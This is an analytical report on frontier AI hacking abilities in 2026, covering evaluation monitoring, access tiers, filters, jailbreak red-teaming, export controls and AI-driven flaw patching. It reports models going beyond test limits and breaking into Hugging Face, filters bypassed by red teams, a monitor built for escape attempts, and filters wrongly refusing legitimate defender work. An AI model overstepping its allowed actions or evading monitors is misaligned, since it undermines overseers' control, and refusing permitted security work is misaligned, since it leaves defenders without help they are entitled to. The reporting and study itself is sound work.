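4. The prompt states which targets and actions are allowed. It tells the model not to use the internet, instead of telling it that there is no internet. In the July incidents that second statement was false, and it may have led Claude to doubt that the systems it found were real.
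5. A monitor that knows these limits follows the model's reasoning, actions and network traffic. If the model goes beyond them, the monitor ends the run and alerts a person.

Irregular also plans to recheck invented company names before each run, since people register new domains all the time. OpenAI now requires monitoring of the model's reasoning in every evaluation that gives tools to a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. Staff paged with one of the most severe alerts have 30 minutes to establish that it is a false alarm. If they can't, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

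Monitoring a hacking test is difficult because the permitted behaviour looks like an attack. As with monitoring employees, most alarms will be false. If one run in 10,000 goes wrong and the monitor wrongly flags 1% of the others, there will be about 100 false alarms for each real one. But it makes sense to set the monitor to be very sensitive, because a tester can end all the flagged runs and repeat the harmless ones. This may also cut short the model's most aggressive legitimate attempts, which would make the model look less capable than it is.

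Sealing the network has a similar drawback, because real attackers use the internet to download tools and look up flaws. A model tested without it may do worse than it would for a criminal. AISI is building finer network controls into its ranges to keep some realism, and its testers now have to justify internet access each time. Anthropic also allows exceptions, after working out with the tester whether they could reliably detect and stop a model that went outside the test.

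## Limiting who can use a model's hacking abilities

A developer whose new model turns out to be good at hacking has to decide who may use that ability. It can publish the weights, sell access through filters, give verified defenders more freedom, invite a short list of organisations, or keep the model for its own staff. Each option keeps out more attackers and more defenders than the one before.

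### Five degrees of access

| Arrangement | Example | For | Against |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open release | GLM-5.2 | Defenders anywhere can run it on their own machines without asking | So can attackers, and nobody can recall it |
| General release with filters | Claude Fable 5 | Everyone gets the model's other abilities | Filters miss some attacks and block some honest work |
| Verified access | GPT-5.5 with Trusted Access for Cyber | Known defenders get help that the public doesn't | Vetting takes time, and a thief can take over a vetted account |
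| Invitation only | Claude Mythos Preview | The developer can pick the users who protect the most people | Small organisations and most countries miss out |
| Internal use only | Google's Big Sleep | Outsiders have no tool to misuse | Outsiders can't point it at their own code |

Clément Delangue, who runs Hugging Face, told Fortune (2026) that open models are the fastest way to reach defenders outside the biggest companies. His company hosts open models, so he has an interest in promoting them, but short lists of approved users do leave people out. European banks, for example, got no access to Mythos Preview, and Mistral then began developing a model of its own.

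The stricter arrangements are easiest to justify when they are temporary. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) describes Project Glasswing as giving defenders time to fix flaws before similar models spread. If the invited organisations repair widely used software, people who never use the model also benefit.

Strict access limits don't guarantee control, though. Contractors used Mythos Preview without permission when only invited organisations were allowed access, and OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face while the company was testing them internally.

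### One model under two names

Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to about 50 organisations in April 2026 and to about 200 by June. On 9 June it released the successor as two products, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) describes as configurations of one model with the same weights. The company put Fable 5 on general sale with filters for hacking, biology, chemistry and distillation, and provided Mythos 5, with some of those filters lifted, to a small number of vetted partners.

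When a filter flags a Fable user's request, the older Claude Opus 4.8 usually answers it instead. In Anthropic's test on flaws in Firefox, Mythos 5 built a working exploit in 88.4% of attempts and Opus 4.8 in 8.8%, so the fallback gives an attacker much less help. It also serves honest users better than a refusal would, because a programmer who sets off the filter by accident still gets a competent answer.

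The split exists only on the servers that run the model. Somebody who stole the weights behind Fable would have Mythos.

In August Anthropic also began offering customers the model's results without letting them talk to it. Business customers can have Mythos 5 scan their code through Claude Security. They receive a list of flaws with severity ratings and suggested fixes, but can't ask the model to write an exploit. Partner companies are building Mythos 5 into their own security products in the same way. This seems a better trade-off than most, since many defenders want patches and don't need to talk to the model. It depends on customers scanning their own code, because a list of unfixed flaws in someone else's program would also help an attacker.

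### How a filter decides

Anthropic screens requests to Fable 5 in two stages. A small program called a probe checks all traffic by reading the model's internal activity, the numbers it computes as it runs. Anything suspicious goes to a separate language model trained to recognise harmful exchanges. The system combines the two results to decide whether to block the conversation. The filters check the model's output as well as the user's request, so they can interrupt a task that began innocently.

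Anthropic sorts requests related to hacking into four classes:

| Class | Examples | What Fable 5's filters should do |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Ransomware, sabotage of power or water systems, hiding from security software | Block everything |
| High-risk dual use | Authorised break-in tests, writing exploits, finding flaws that other available models can't find | Block, until Anthropic can better recognise trustworthy users |
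| Low-risk dual use | Scanning public systems, finding flaws that other tools already find | Allow many, block a large fraction |
| Benign | Secure coding, installing patches, analysing logs, taking malware apart | Allow |

Requests in the middle classes are hard to judge because they rarely show who owns the target, and a tester with a signed contract may type the same commands as an attacker.

Any filter misses some harmful requests and blocks some harmless ones, and moving the threshold to reduce one error usually increases the other. For Fable 5, Anthropic chose to block more. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) calls the extra caution a "safety margin", a band of probably harmless requests that the filters block anyway. Someone who finds a way to get slightly past the filters then tends to get help only with requests in this band, which are not very dangerous.

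A filter has more chances to catch an attack during a long job. When Anthropic ran Fable 5 on a test of exploit writing, the filters flagged 407 of 410 attempts, after 27 turns on average. If each step were an independent chance to catch the attack, a filter that misses 90% of harmful steps would miss all of 27 steps only about 6% of the time. False alarms also add up over a long job. A filter that wrongly flags one harmless step in 200 would interrupt about 39% of honest users' jobs that take 100 steps. Real errors tend to cluster, so these figures overstate both effects, but they help explain why an agent that works for hours is more likely to run into a filter than someone who asks one question.

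### Harm that gets through

Before the release, Anthropic expected its filters to withstand several days of continuous attack by top experts. The test results roughly matched that expectation. AISI's red team needed only a few hours to get answers to single questions about finding and exploiting flaws. With about two more days, it sometimes got the model to complete several steps of an attack, but not reliably a whole one. Trajectory Labs, a testing company, got Opus 4.8, running with nearly the same filters, to exploit a Firefox flaw, using a method that took five days to adapt from an earlier version. No tester found a universal jailbreak, which would unlock most or all hacking tasks.

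The safeguards looked stronger in a public contest. Contestants made about 100,000 attempts, which Anthropic equates to roughly 1,000 hours of work, and succeeded twice, both times on simpler tasks. But they couldn't heavily automate their attacks or go back a step when blocked, and their target was again Opus 4.8 with similar filters. Anthropic's own automated attacker, which could go back, completed 5% of its tasks on Fable 5, compared with 57% on Opus 4.8 and 73% on Opus 4.7, both with their normal safeguards.

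That is a large improvement, and probably enough to discourage casual criminals. It is less reassuring against RAND's OC3 attackers, who have ten professionals and several months. Anthropic responds by watching for successful attacks and shutting them down, and it keeps Fable customers' data for 30 days to do this. *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* acknowledges that this policy hurts Anthropic with customers.

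OpenAI reports similar progress in *Path to Astra* (2026). GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a set of hacking jailbreak tests, while GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59%. OpenAI also uses separate filters, so the share of requests that succeed in practice should be lower than the 8.5% that Astra didn't refuse.

A filter also can't block misuse when it is switched off, as biological filters were for 133 million exchanges that Anthropic's contractors had. The company later searched those exchanges and found no clearly concerning misuse, but a filter that wrongly blocked one exchange in 10,000 would have stopped about 13,000 harmless ones. Nearly every block on traffic like this is a mistake, which is why users complain. The filter is still worth running, because a single successful request for help with a biological weapon could outweigh all the inconvenience.

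### Defenders who are turned away

Safeguards can also block legitimate security work, which led Hugging Face's security staff to use an open-weight model in July 2026. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the team had to submit real attack commands and malicious code to reconstruct an intrusion from a log of more than 17,000 events, and this triggered the commercial models' safeguards. The team ran GLM-5.2 on its own machines instead and finished in hours a job that would usually take days. This also kept the attackers' data, and the credentials mentioned in it, inside the company.

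Open Source For You (2026) identifies Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol as two of the models that declined. Anthropic's published rules were reasonable, but Fable's filters didn't follow them closely. The rules classify log analysis, incident response and taking malware apart as benign uses, so Fable shouldn't have declined. They also list secure coding as benign, yet SC Media cites the security veteran Matt Suiche, who found after the June release that asking Fable to "write secure code" triggered the safeguards.

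Hugging Face says its experience is not an argument against safeguards on commercial models, but it advises other companies to have a capable open model tested and ready before an incident. That would be good advice even if filters improved, because logs of a break-in often contain passwords that a company shouldn't send to anyone. American developers also have a commercial reason to fix the problem. Soni and Singh report for Reuters on fears that refusals will push security customers towards Chinese models.

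Biologists face a similar obstacle. Anthropic says Fable still passes requests in virology, toxicology and molecular design to a weaker model, so it isn't yet usable for professional biology research or drug development.

### OpenAI's checks on the user

A filter can't check a contract that isn't in the conversation, so OpenAI relies more on knowing who the user is. In April 2026 it began expanding its Trusted Access for Cyber programme to thousands of individual defenders and hundreds of teams, according to its *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026).

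By May there were three levels of access. OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) illustrates them with a published flaw in React, a popular tool for building websites. When a user asks for a working exploit, the ordinary version of GPT-5.5 refuses and offers something safer, such as a scanner for vulnerable versions. A verified defender gets the exploit and a vulnerable test server to try it on, but the model still refuses to attack a live website. GPT-5.5-Cyber, which OpenAI offered to a smaller group under closer checks, will attack the live site. OpenAI trained it mainly to refuse less, and it is not much more skilled than GPT-5.5.

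The request in the example names a website but doesn't prove that the user is allowed to attack it, and an identity check doesn't establish that either. A verified professional could choose the wrong target, and a thief who took over the account would have the same access. OpenAI therefore requires phishing-resistant logins, and says wider access depends on knowing more about the systems users target and whether they have permission.

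Developers also have to verify defenders before an attack happens. OpenAI admitted Hugging Face to the programme only after the break-in, and by then Hugging Face had already done its analysis with GLM-5.2. In August OpenAI released a less restricted GPT-5.6-Cyber for vetted defenders, many of whom had been getting frequent refusals, according to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026).

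On 7 August, OpenAI announced that it couldn't rule out "Critical" hacking ability in its Astra model, and on 1 September it confirmed that Astra was its first model to reach that level. OpenAI's definition of "Critical" includes models that can develop working zero-day exploits for many well-protected systems without human help. The company delayed parts of Astra's development and release for several weeks to strengthen its safeguards, then released it broadly on 3 September. At first, only a small group of testers could use it for advanced hacking work. Members of a defensive programme called Daybreak Blue were due to get access next.

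Astra also refuses a wider range of requests from accounts that OpenAI considers high-risk. A separate monitor can pause a task if the model itself seems to be doing something unauthorised, and OpenAI warns that this may interrupt long jobs unrelated to security.

Anthropic released a filtered public Mythos model two months after its first restricted one, while OpenAI released Astra within four weeks of its first warning. The shorter gap doesn't prove OpenAI was careless, since it had been strengthening its hacking safeguards with each release since February. It is harder to judge whether a developer should release a model publicly at all when it rates the model's hacking ability as critical. That depends on how well the filters work, which experts have so far partly defeated within days, and on how soon attackers could get a similar model elsewhere.

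### The order of 12 June

Three days after Fable 5 and Mythos 5 came out, the US Department of Commerce ordered Anthropic to suspend access to both for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. American export law treats showing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the country as a "deemed export", which can need a licence. Anthropic couldn't reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. The law firm Greenberg Traurig called the order the first known American use of export controls of this kind.

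The order followed a report by Amazon researchers, who had bypassed Fable's safeguards and got the model to identify several software flaws. In one case it also wrote code showing how to exploit a flaw. Anthropic then tried the same tasks on other models. Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the open-weight Kimi K2.7 found the same flaws, and even Anthropic's small Haiku 4.5 could produce the exploit code.

If that account is right, the order was poorly targeted. A jailbreak works as well for an American as for a foreigner, and anyone abroad could have downloaded Kimi K2.7. Officials can't immediately tell how serious a jailbreak of a leading hacking model is, so a pause of a few days would have been defensible, but Fable stayed off for nearly three weeks. Anthropic says the letter gave no details of the government's concern, so the public has to rely mostly on the company's version of events. Anthropic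 objected that the order didn't follow a transparent process set out in law and based on technical facts.

On 26 June the government let a list of approved American organisations use Mythos 5 again while keeping Fable 5 blocked. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, but it presumably came back first because officials could name everyone who would have it. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick kept the right to change the list "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). This made it hard for defenders to plan around having access.

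Lutnick withdrew the controls on 30 June, and Fable returned the next day. By then, Anthropic had promised government testers earlier access to its models and safeguards, along with computing power for their research. It had also trained a filter that blocks Amazon's technique in more than 99% of cases, although Anthropic's evidence indicated that the technique had given attackers nothing new. The new filter flags more harmless requests during routine coding.

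In the same weeks, the government applied a milder form of control to OpenAI by asking it to stagger the release of GPT-5.6 Sol. The model went first to about 20 partners whom officials had individually approved. The Next Web's *OpenAI releases its most powerful AI model to just 20 partners* (2026) reports that the company warned against making such gated access the default. According to Quartz (2026), the general release began on 9 July, after the government agreed to it.

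Part of the problem in June was that there was no agreed way to rate how severe a jailbreak was. Anthropic has since drafted a scale from 0 to 4 with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. It scores a jailbreak on four factors: how far it takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many tasks it works on, how little effort it needs, and how easily others could find it. A jailbreak that scores zero on the first factor is rated zero overall.

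Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a software flaw that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that got a model to find the flaw before any other tool could would have been serious. The same finding would rate zero today because every scanner detects the flaw. Amazon's finding would probably rate very low by this rule. The scale is a sensible start, but governments should want someone other than the developer to do the scoring.

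### Findings that are dangerous in themselves

Filters and access lists control how a model is used and who can use it, but they don't help once a developer's own model has discovered something that would be dangerous no matter who had it.

On 30 November 2026 Anthropic published four papers by an internal Claude model on lattice cryptography, a type of encryption meant to withstand quantum computers. Three support the security of some lattice systems. The fourth describes a much faster quantum attack on certain related problems. In *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography*, a panel of cryptographers concluded that the attack doesn't break the two American standards, ML-KEM and ML-DSA (Cryptography Incident Review Group, 2026). The panel expected the attack to improve, but still advised organisations to continue moving to encryption designed to resist quantum computers.

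Other discoveries remain unpublished. The Record's *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat* (2026) reports that they concern encryption already in use and led American officials to urge a faster switch, though the officials saw no "immediate and widespread threat". The New York Times then reported that the National Security Agency (NSA) had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their cryptography research and leave further work to a small team coordinating with the agency. The companies' *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* (2026), published on 5 December, announced no pause. The companies said they had restricted access to the findings and were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping others develop new attacks.

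There is a good case for keeping the details secret for a while. Replacing an encryption method across banks, phones and government networks takes years, far longer than patching a program. Anyone who has recorded encrypted messages in the meantime can read them once the method fails.

Stopping the research is harder to justify. In *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography, not less*, the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser (2026) argues for careful disclosure but against slowing down, because nobody can assume discoveries will stay inside one country or a few laboratories. The lattice papers support this view, since a pause before that work would have prevented the three reassuring results as well as the attack. If rival models are only months behind, they may find the same weaknesses long before everyone has changed their encryption. The NSA has a mixed interest here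 too, because it breaks foreign codes as well as protecting American ones.

Until organisations finish the switch, the companies have to guard the unpublished findings as closely as their weights. But output limits do little to protect a few pages of mathematics, just as they do little to protect a training method.

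## Using AI to find and fix flaws before attackers do

The defenders with early access to Mythos Preview could use it to find flaws, but finding a flaw protects nobody until someone writes a patch (a code change that removes the flaw) and users install it. AI has made finding flaws much faster, but people still have to do most of the work that follows.

### One flaw's path to repair

wolfSSL is an open-source encryption library, with code that anyone can read, and billions of devices use it. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that Mythos Preview found a flaw in it and built an exploit that could forge security certificates, which browsers use to recognise genuine websites. An attacker could have used a forged certificate to run a convincing fake bank site. The library's developers have since patched the flaw.

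A flaw like this normally goes through six steps. An open-source project's maintainers, the people who look after its code, do much of the work, often as volunteers.

| Step | What happens | What AI has changed | What still waits for people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discovery | Someone searches the code for mistakes | One company can scan over 1,000 projects in a few months | Choosing where to look |
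| Confirmation | The finder reproduces the flaw and judges how serious it is | Models can write a test attack | Specialists check the result and look for an existing fix |
| Private report | The finder tells the maintainers, usually 90 days before going public | Models write reports quickly, including bad ones | Maintainers read and judge each report |
| Patch | The maintainers change the code | Models can propose a change | Maintainers make sure it doesn't break other programs |
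| Release | The project publishes the new version | Attackers can use models to study what changed | Distributors prepare their own versions |
| Installation | Everyone who runs the software updates it | Little so far | Owners test the update and find every copy |

Anthropic's early figures show the number of flaws falling at each stage from detection to patching. By 22 May, Mythos Preview had flagged 6,202 flaws in open-source projects as high or critical in severity. Reviewers had checked 1,752 of them and confirmed 1,587 as real, though only 1,094 were as serious as the model had estimated. Anthropic had told maintainers about roughly 530 serious flaws, and they had patched 75. A serious flaw took two weeks to patch on average, and some maintainers asked the company to send reports more slowly.

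A patch protects those who install it but also helps attackers, who can compare the old and new versions to find the flaw. RSOC's *Ninety minutes from patch to attack* reports that attackers took ninety minutes to exploit one WordPress flaw after its patch was released.

Large companies used to test each patch at length in case it broke something. Michael Daniel, a former White House cybersecurity coordinator interviewed in Khaleej Times' *'Tech debt coming due'* (2026), says they no longer have time to do so. He compares a 1% risk that a patch breaks something with an attack that could cost $50 million. If the breakage would cost $1 million, its expected cost is $10,000. Delaying the patch is then the worse choice if it raises the chance of the attack by more than 1 in 5,000.

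### What the main programmes have achieved

In August 2025 DARPA, the US military's research agency, finished a two-year contest called the AI Cyber Challenge. Teams built systems that had to find and patch flaws in real open-source programs without human help. In the final, the systems found 54 flaws that the organisers had planted and patched 43 of them. They also found 18 flaws that nobody had planted. The average cost was about $152 per task. So AI could already find and patch flaws cheaply, but nobody had to persuade maintainers to accept the patches for the planted flaws.

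Google uses one agent, Big Sleep, to find flaws and another, CodeMender, to fix them. Big Sleep found its first real zero-day in late 2024, according to HotHardware's *Anthropic Project Glasswing Targets Safer AI Agents Before They Go Rogue* (2026). CodeMender, which Google announced in October 2025, writes patches and tests whether they break anything. In its first six months, it contributed 72 fixes to open-source projects, and researchers reviewed each one before sending it.

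OpenAI announced its own security agent, Aardvark, the same month and later renamed it Codex Security. The agent studies a whole program to work out what an attacker would want from it, then checks each new change to the code. When it suspects a flaw, it tries to trigger the flaw in a sandbox and proposes a patch for a person to approve. In OpenAI's tests, it found 92% of known and planted flaws. Checking changes as programmers make them is especially useful because flaws caught before release don't need an emergency update.

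Anthropic's Project Glasswing is much larger. The company committed up to $100 million in credits for using its models and $4 million in donations to open-source security organisations. Among the early partners, Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser, and the internet company Cloudflare found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them serious. CNA's *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams* reports that partners found at least 129,000 verified flaws between April and July. Anthropic thinks the true impact is at least five times higher because only some partners answered its survey. That estimate could be too high if the partners that found the most flaws were also the most likely to answer.

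Repairs have been fastest where companies own the code. In three weeks, business customers used Claude Security, Anthropic's scanning product, to patch over 2,100 flaws in their own software, even though the product ran on a weaker model than Mythos Preview. These companies can tell their own engineers to fix a flaw that day, instead of reporting it to a volunteer and asking for a fix.

### Counting flaws and fixes

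Most publicly known flaws get a CVE number, which identifies them in a shared international list. Clubic's *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025* (2026) reports more than 100,000 new entries by mid-November. In October, Microsoft fixed over 1,400 flaws, more than in any earlier full year, according to Krebs on Security's *Microsoft Patches More Than 1,400 Security Flaws* (2026). Microsoft attributes the volume to language models.

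The security firm VulnCheck estimates that attackers exploit about 1.4% of recorded flaws, a share that has hardly changed. If that share holds while the total doubles, the number of exploited flaws will also double, from about 700 to 1,400. Daniel puts the historical rate at 5% or 6%, so the estimate depends on what is counted. By either estimate, attackers never use the vast majority of flaws, and defenders must decide which to fix first.

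Anthropic keeps a public ledger of the flaws its models find in open-source software. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) counted 217 marked as fixed on 2 November. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026) adds that maintainers had received reports of another 4,866. The share fixed is about 4%, but it depends on which total is used.

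| Total used for comparison | Number of findings | Share marked fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Everything Anthropic's models had flagged | 37,966 | 0.6% |
| Everything in the public ledger | 7,349 | 3.0% |
| Everything reported to maintainers, including the fixed flaws | 5,083 | 4.3% |

There is clearly a backlog. The ledger gained only 15 fixes in about two months, and at that rate fixing the 4,866 flaws would take more than 50 years. But the ledger probably misses many fixes. Garrity (2026) noticed in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* that Anthropic's dashboard showed 421 patched flaws when the ledger listed 202.

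The ratio also falls when Anthropic reports flaws faster. Garrity's earlier count puts it at about 9%. Anthropic then sent maintainers thousands more reports, which halved the ratio even though no flaw had become harder to fix. The ledger also covers only open-source projects. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026), which checked VulnCheck's criticism against the dashboard, points out that the ledger leaves out flaws that partners such as Microsoft and Cisco find and quietly patch in their own products.

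Some reports will never lead to a fix because they describe nothing that needs fixing. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the data-transfer tool curl, received 45 reports and had analysed 34 by early November. Of those 34, 19 were not vulnerabilities and six were real but low severity. Garrity also found that Claude rated 91.5% of flaws as high or critical, while the projects' maintainers gave that rating to only 51.3%. A maintainer who trusted Claude's ratings would therefore interrupt other work for many flaws that could wait.

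When Anthropic launched its OSS Scanner in October, it had checked only about 6,000 of its 29,000 candidate flaws by hand. Maintainers who sign up get reports directly from the model and check them themselves. This removes the queue at Anthropic but shifts the work to maintainers, who may have even less time. However, a maintainer who knows the code can often judge a report faster than an outside reviewer.

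VulnCheck also finds it underwhelming that attackers exploited only two of the 442 CVEs that credit Anthropic. We can't conclude much from that figure, because a dangerous flaw also goes unexploited if defenders fix it in time. A fairer test would be to track similar flaws that nobody reported, but researchers can't easily do that without leaving people exposed.

### PHP, from discovery to attack

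In October 2026, the operators of millions of websites had to update PHP, a programming language used by about 71% of sites, according to Tom's Hardware's *Lack of staff and funding likely led to the recent PHP security* (2026). PHP's *News Archive* (2026) describes two flaws, soon nicknamed PHP2Shell, that could let an attacker run code on a web server without a password.

The early history below comes from @IT's *PHP重大脆弱性は「始まり」に過ぎない？* (2026). *PHP2Shell* (2026) by Fastly, a company that filters web traffic, covers the hours around the release, and Hacktron's *PHP2Shell* (2026) covers the attempt on 17 October. Times are in UTC.

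| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 2024 | A developer working for the PHP Foundation notices a problem with how PHP handles running out of memory |
| 30 July 2026 | The security firm Calif starts an audit of PHP |
| 11 August | A Calif researcher shows that attackers could use the problem to run code, and OpenAI independently reports the same cause |
| 24 August and 18 September | The security firm Wiz, then OpenAI, report further ways to attack |
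| 17 October | Amazon's decoy servers record an attempted attack |
| 20 October, about 15:00 | The flaws' CVE numbers spread online |
| 20 October, 19:30 | PHP brings the release forward by a day |
| 20 October, about 20:00 | Calif accidentally publishes a video of its attack |
| 21 October, 03:59 | Fastly sees the first scan by a tool named after the flaws |
| 21 October, 07:41 | Chainguard, a security company with advance access to the patch, releases it early |
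| 21 October, 14:00 | PHP releases the official patch |
| By 26 October | An attack has succeeded on a researcher's decoy servers |
| 19 November | More than half of the exposed servers still have no patch |

The Calif researcher used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A security consultant quoted in ITPro's *The PHP incident offers some important lessons for IT leaders* (2026) says a person decided where to look. The report came 12 days after the audit started, and the official patch came 71 days after the report.

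The developers had known about part of the problem for two years. They had put other work first because nobody knew how to attack it, and some proposed fixes would have broken existing programs. The security team then tried to agree on a fix by consensus and failed. The PHP Foundation called this a "structural failure" and now plans to settle such disputes by majority vote. Even if an AI tool had written a patch in minutes, the team would still have had to decide which programs it was acceptable to break. The foundation has one full-time employee and 14 mostly part-time contractors, and since July its security team had also dealt with more than 100 reports that were invalid, duplicated or impossible to reproduce.

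According to Mynavi News' *PHPの重大脆弱性、情報流出と修正版の先行公開で混乱* (2026), the foundation sharply criticised Chainguard for releasing the fix early, because attackers could study it before other users had it. But the scanning had started almost four hours before the release, so Chainguard can't have triggered it. Not every scan was hostile, since about a third of the 250,000 requests that Fastly stored were labelled by their senders as defensive checks.

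Installation was the hardest step. London's Metropolitan Police and Dutch government services took websites offline, and Australia's cyber agency took down the site that carried its advice on the flaws. OVHcloud's *php2shell* (2026) describes how the French hosting company patched 5,000 servers hosting more than 6 million websites. The company offers 15 versions of PHP, eight of which had no official fix, so its engineers wrote their own. Most site owners don't have such engineers, and nearly 73% of PHP installations were running versions past the end of normal support.

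Even so, mass break-ins did not follow, and some experts called the alarm overblown. Root.cz's *PHP2Shell je nyní úspěšně zneužíván v reálném prostředí* (2026) reports that a second expert confirmed the attack on the decoy servers. Three weeks after the patch, attackers had made millions of attempts, but only a handful of break-ins had been confirmed. By 19 November, Cybernews' *PHP won't let admins catch a break* (2026) reported dozens of compromised firewalls and a breach of a network affiliated with the US government. Investigators suspected that hackers linked to China were behind the breach.

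The number may be small partly because attackers had to adapt the exploit to each target. Hacktron's *Which Models Can Exploit PHP2Shell?* describes a test in which five models received a working exploit and had to adapt it to a particular website on an isolated network. Claude Mythos 5.1 succeeded in about three and a half hours and GPT-5.6 Sol in about six. The three open-weight models failed, including GLM-5.3, which tried for more than 20 hours. This was a single task set by a security vendor, but it suggests that closed models' lead gave website owners extra time. Owners who still haven't installed the patch will lose that protection when open models catch up.

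### Who gains

*What policy makers need to know about AI safety and security* (Rescorla, 2026) argues that attackers have the advantage and may keep it for some time. They have tools similar to the defenders' and will probably find many of the same flaws. They can use a flaw as soon as they find it, while defenders have to get a patch onto every machine. An attacker also needs only one flaw that works, and a model can read far more code than a person can.

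The strongest opposing argument comes from Mozilla engineer Bobby Holley, who argues that a program contains a finite number of defects, so defenders who keep removing them will eventually remove them all. Defenders usually have the source code, which outsiders may lack, and can search it before release. They may also get early access to the best models. Once they fix a flaw and users update, attackers can no longer exploit it, even if they had already found it.

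Rescorla accepts that Holley may eventually be right but objects that Firefox is a poor example, because Mozilla had Mythos Preview before attackers had anything similar. Holley's argument also depends on defenders removing flaws faster than programmers add them. Suppose current models can find 100 flaws in a program and its maintainers fix three a week. If new code adds one flaw a week, the maintainers clear the backlog in 50 weeks. If it adds two, they need 100 weeks, and if it adds three, they never finish. A better model may find flaws that current models miss, which would make the backlog longer.

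Duplicate reports offer some evidence for both sides. More than a third of the entries that Anthropic added to its ledger between September and November were duplicates. If separate searches keep finding the same flaws, the number that current models can find may be fairly small, as Holley's argument requires. But the overlap also makes it more likely that an attacker with a similar model will find those flaws too, which is Rescorla's point. This evidence is weak, because some of the duplicates may be Anthropic's own scans finding the same flaw twice.

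Daniel expects a chaotic period and then safer software, because developers will use the same tools to check programs before releasing them. That is plausible for new software from well-staffed companies. Firefox and large cloud services already have engineers to fix flaws and can send updates to users within days, so AI probably helps their defenders more than their attackers. Rescorla's view seems right for small open-source libraries and abandoned websites, since finding flaws faster helps little if nobody is there to fix them.

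### What could tip the balance

The cheapest improvement would be to save maintainers' time. Anthropic offered 25 times as much in credits for its models as in donations to open-source security groups, although a shortage of people was already holding up the work. A report is much more useful if it includes a way to reproduce the flaw, an honest severity rating and a tested patch. Companies that rely on a project could also lend it engineers to help with decisions that an outside model has no authority to make. Rescorla would give priority to critical systems such as hospitals and power networks, and to widely used open-source software with no large company behind it.

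Rewriting old programs could remove whole classes of flaws at once. Both PHP flaws involve mistakes in handling memory, which languages such as Rust are designed to prevent. People rarely rewrote large programs because it took too long, but AI has made it much faster. Rescorla cites Bun, a tool for running JavaScript, whose developers used Anthropic's Fable model to move it to Rust in less than two weeks. There are fewer examples of moving from C, the older language behind much of the internet, including PHP. People can't carefully review so much new code, so a rewrite may replace familiar flaws with unknown ones. Gekker and colleagues ranked research into generating more secure code fifth in importance among their priorities for AI security.

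Old devices are harder to fix. The maker of a router or hospital scanner may have stopped supporting it or gone out of business, and the owner may have no way to install a patch even if somebody writes one. In those cases owners have to replace the device, disconnect it or put a filter in front of it. OVHcloud was using a filter to look for PHP attacks before the official patch came out. Simple precautions can also help before anyone knows about a flaw. According to the consultant in ITPro, the confirmed PHP break-ins mainly involved firewalls whose management pages were open to the internet, and the owners could have closed those pages at any time.

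## Paying for security and dividing the work with governments

Fixing flaws, guarding weights and watching for misuse all take money and staff. None of the leading developers (OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta and xAI) has published a budget for protecting its models or reported how many people work on it full time. Their disclosures are mostly about delays and reassigned staff, and most come from Anthropic.

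The closest thing to a published price for security covers measures against misuse and excludes protecting model weights from theft. According to Observer's *Dario Amodei Warns of A.I.’s Direst Risks* (2026), Amodei wrote in January that filters against biological weapons make up close to 5% of the cost of running some of Anthropic's models. The article also gives a projected 2025 revenue of $4.5 billion and a gross margin of 40%, which implies that providing the service cost about $2.7 billion. If all of that went on running models, and filters made up 5% of the cost for every model, the filters would have cost about $135 million that year. The real figure must be lower, since only some models come close to 5%.

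### Anthropic's hardening in 2026

In early April 2026, Anthropic's security team concluded that the company's exposure was growing faster than its defences. Mythos was capable enough to attract well-funded attackers, AI agents were doing far more of the company's internal work, and engineers kept adding infrastructure. The team directed a company-wide effort that took priority over other work, including research where necessary.

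Anthropic reports that about 150 product engineers moved to security, reliability and privacy. Some researchers left pretraining and reinforcement learning (a later stage that trains a model by rewarding success) to work on safeguards and security. Product teams stopped developing most new features. Teams worked on measures such as cutting the number of accounts with permanent access to model weights and blocking outbound traffic. Each team had to meet strict criteria before returning to its old job, and most had done so by early summer.

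Anthropic has not put a price on this work. If an engineer costs the company $500,000 a year, 150 engineers would cost about $19 million for three months. The company may have lost more than that by not building the features they would otherwise have worked on.

Anthropic moved a large part of its staff to security and covered its own systems, but it admits that the effort missed evaluations, especially those run by outside testers. The incidents it disclosed in July happened during such evaluations. In August, Anthropic paused its riskier reinforcement learning for several weeks while it built a monitor for escape attempts.

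The second effort became public on 30 November, when Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). In it he rejects a full pause in AI development as infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. But he argues that developers should slow down enough to build it safely, and he lists steps that Anthropic has taken without waiting for a law.

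The main step was a delay of at least six weeks to the pretraining of Anthropic's next frontier model, from November to January. Mathur, in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*, lists the others:

- Dozens of technical staff had already moved to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, and more than 100 others were now joining them, including senior team leaders.
- Anthropic had set up highly restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models, and planned to move more research into similar places to protect its methods.
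- It had found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems.
- It was replacing outside software with its own, partly written by Claude.

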